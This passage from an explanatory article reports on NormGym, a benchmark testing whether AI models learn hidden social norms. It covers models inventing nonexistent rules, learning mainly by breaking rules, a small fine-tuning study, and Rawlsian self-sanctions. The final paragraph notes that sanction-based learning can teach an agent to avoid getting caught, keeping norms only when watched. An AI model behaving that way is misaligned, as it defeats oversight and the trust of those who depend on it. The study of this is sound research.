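NormGym's own analysis of what the models believed supports the same conclusion. Like the Bayesian learner, Claude Opus 5 found real norms along with many imaginary ones. Of the separate rules in its final guesses, 43% had no basis in the real norm and another 29% only restated the instructions. In one case it described the bend in the queue correctly, then added an exit route and several no-go areas that did not exist.

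### Learning from other people's mistakes

The models in NormGym learned norms mainly by breaking them. Their guesses about a rule improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw someone else punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. This is a bad way to learn in a hospital, for example, where a newcomer should not have to wake a patient to find out that this is forbidden. The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps, then kept breaking rules without learning much more.

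In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without being penalized. Because the game penalizes every violation, any one of those moves was enough to refute the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol revised this conclusion only after it was penalized itself.

How the researchers presented the evidence may explain part of this. The models could look back over ten steps, and each record showed whether the newcomer had been sanctioned. They also kept up to five older incidents of this kind in memory. The researchers describe no similar record of other agents' sanctions, which appeared as red crosses in the picture. A model with a full written record of everyone's sanctions might learn more from others. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or about equally on others'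 experience and their own.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay measures an agent's competence by how close its results come to those of an agent that already knows the norms. If an agent can discover a rule only by breaking it and being penalised, it can never fully match those results. The harm from breaking the rule is trivial in a simulated café, but not if the rule is about injections.

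### Training models to learn norms

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by fine-tuning it on 33 of the rules. They then tested it on the other 17, which came from the same families.

| What the model practised | Tests passed in the café |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Picking the hidden rule from a list | 3.9% |
| Choosing a permitted and efficient action | 2.0% |
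| Judging whether another agent's move broke the rule | 0% |
| Choosing actions and judging others' moves | 13.7% |

The best result was 7 passes in 51 tests (three for each of 17 rules), so the rows differ by only a few tests. Practice in choosing actions rewarded the model for matching a planner that knew the rule, which is close to imitation with feedback. This practice alone produced one pass. Combining it with judging others produced the best result, which suggests that learning what the community condemns, as well as how to act, may help.

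After the combined training, the model judged other agents' moves correctly 84% of the time on the exercises, up from 53%. But when it had to discover a new rule over 200 steps, it hardly changed its beliefs after watching others. The model was very small, so the result does not show that fine-tuning would fail on a stronger one.

### When the norm is unjust or nobody is watching

NormGym makes sanctions unusually easy to interpret because the rule never changes, the other agents follow scripts, and the red cross appears immediately and in public. On a ward, a reprimand might come the next day in private, and the nurse might not know whether it was about the noise or the route. But the game is harder than real life in another respect, since its rules have no purpose that a newcomer could guess. On the ward, anyone who knows that patients need sleep has a good idea why the staff avoid the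 door.

Because the rules are arbitrary, the tests also don't measure whether a model can recognise a bad norm. Staff who shun a patient might glare at anyone who visits, and a competent newcomer would learn from those glares to stay away. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) criticise several methods, including Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's, because agents that learn norms from existing behaviour may spread unethical ones.

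Their remedy is a sanction that an agent applies to itself. In a simulated berry harvest, an agent gains 0.4 points when it improves the well-being of the worst-off agent, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't. The researchers compare this to satisfaction and guilt. Groups of these agents shared more fairly than groups without the sanction, and their worst-off members were better off. The designers took the principle of helping the worst-off from the philosopher John Rawls, and the agents did not learn it by watching anyone.

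Learning from sanctions can also teach an agent to avoid getting caught. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay therefore distinguishes competence from compliance, which means keeping to a community's norms even when a violation would probably go unpunished. A shopper who pays only while the cameras work is competent but not compliant. One would measure compliance by counting all of an agent's violations, punished or not. Tests in NormGym cannot separate compliance from competence, because a red cross follows every violation.
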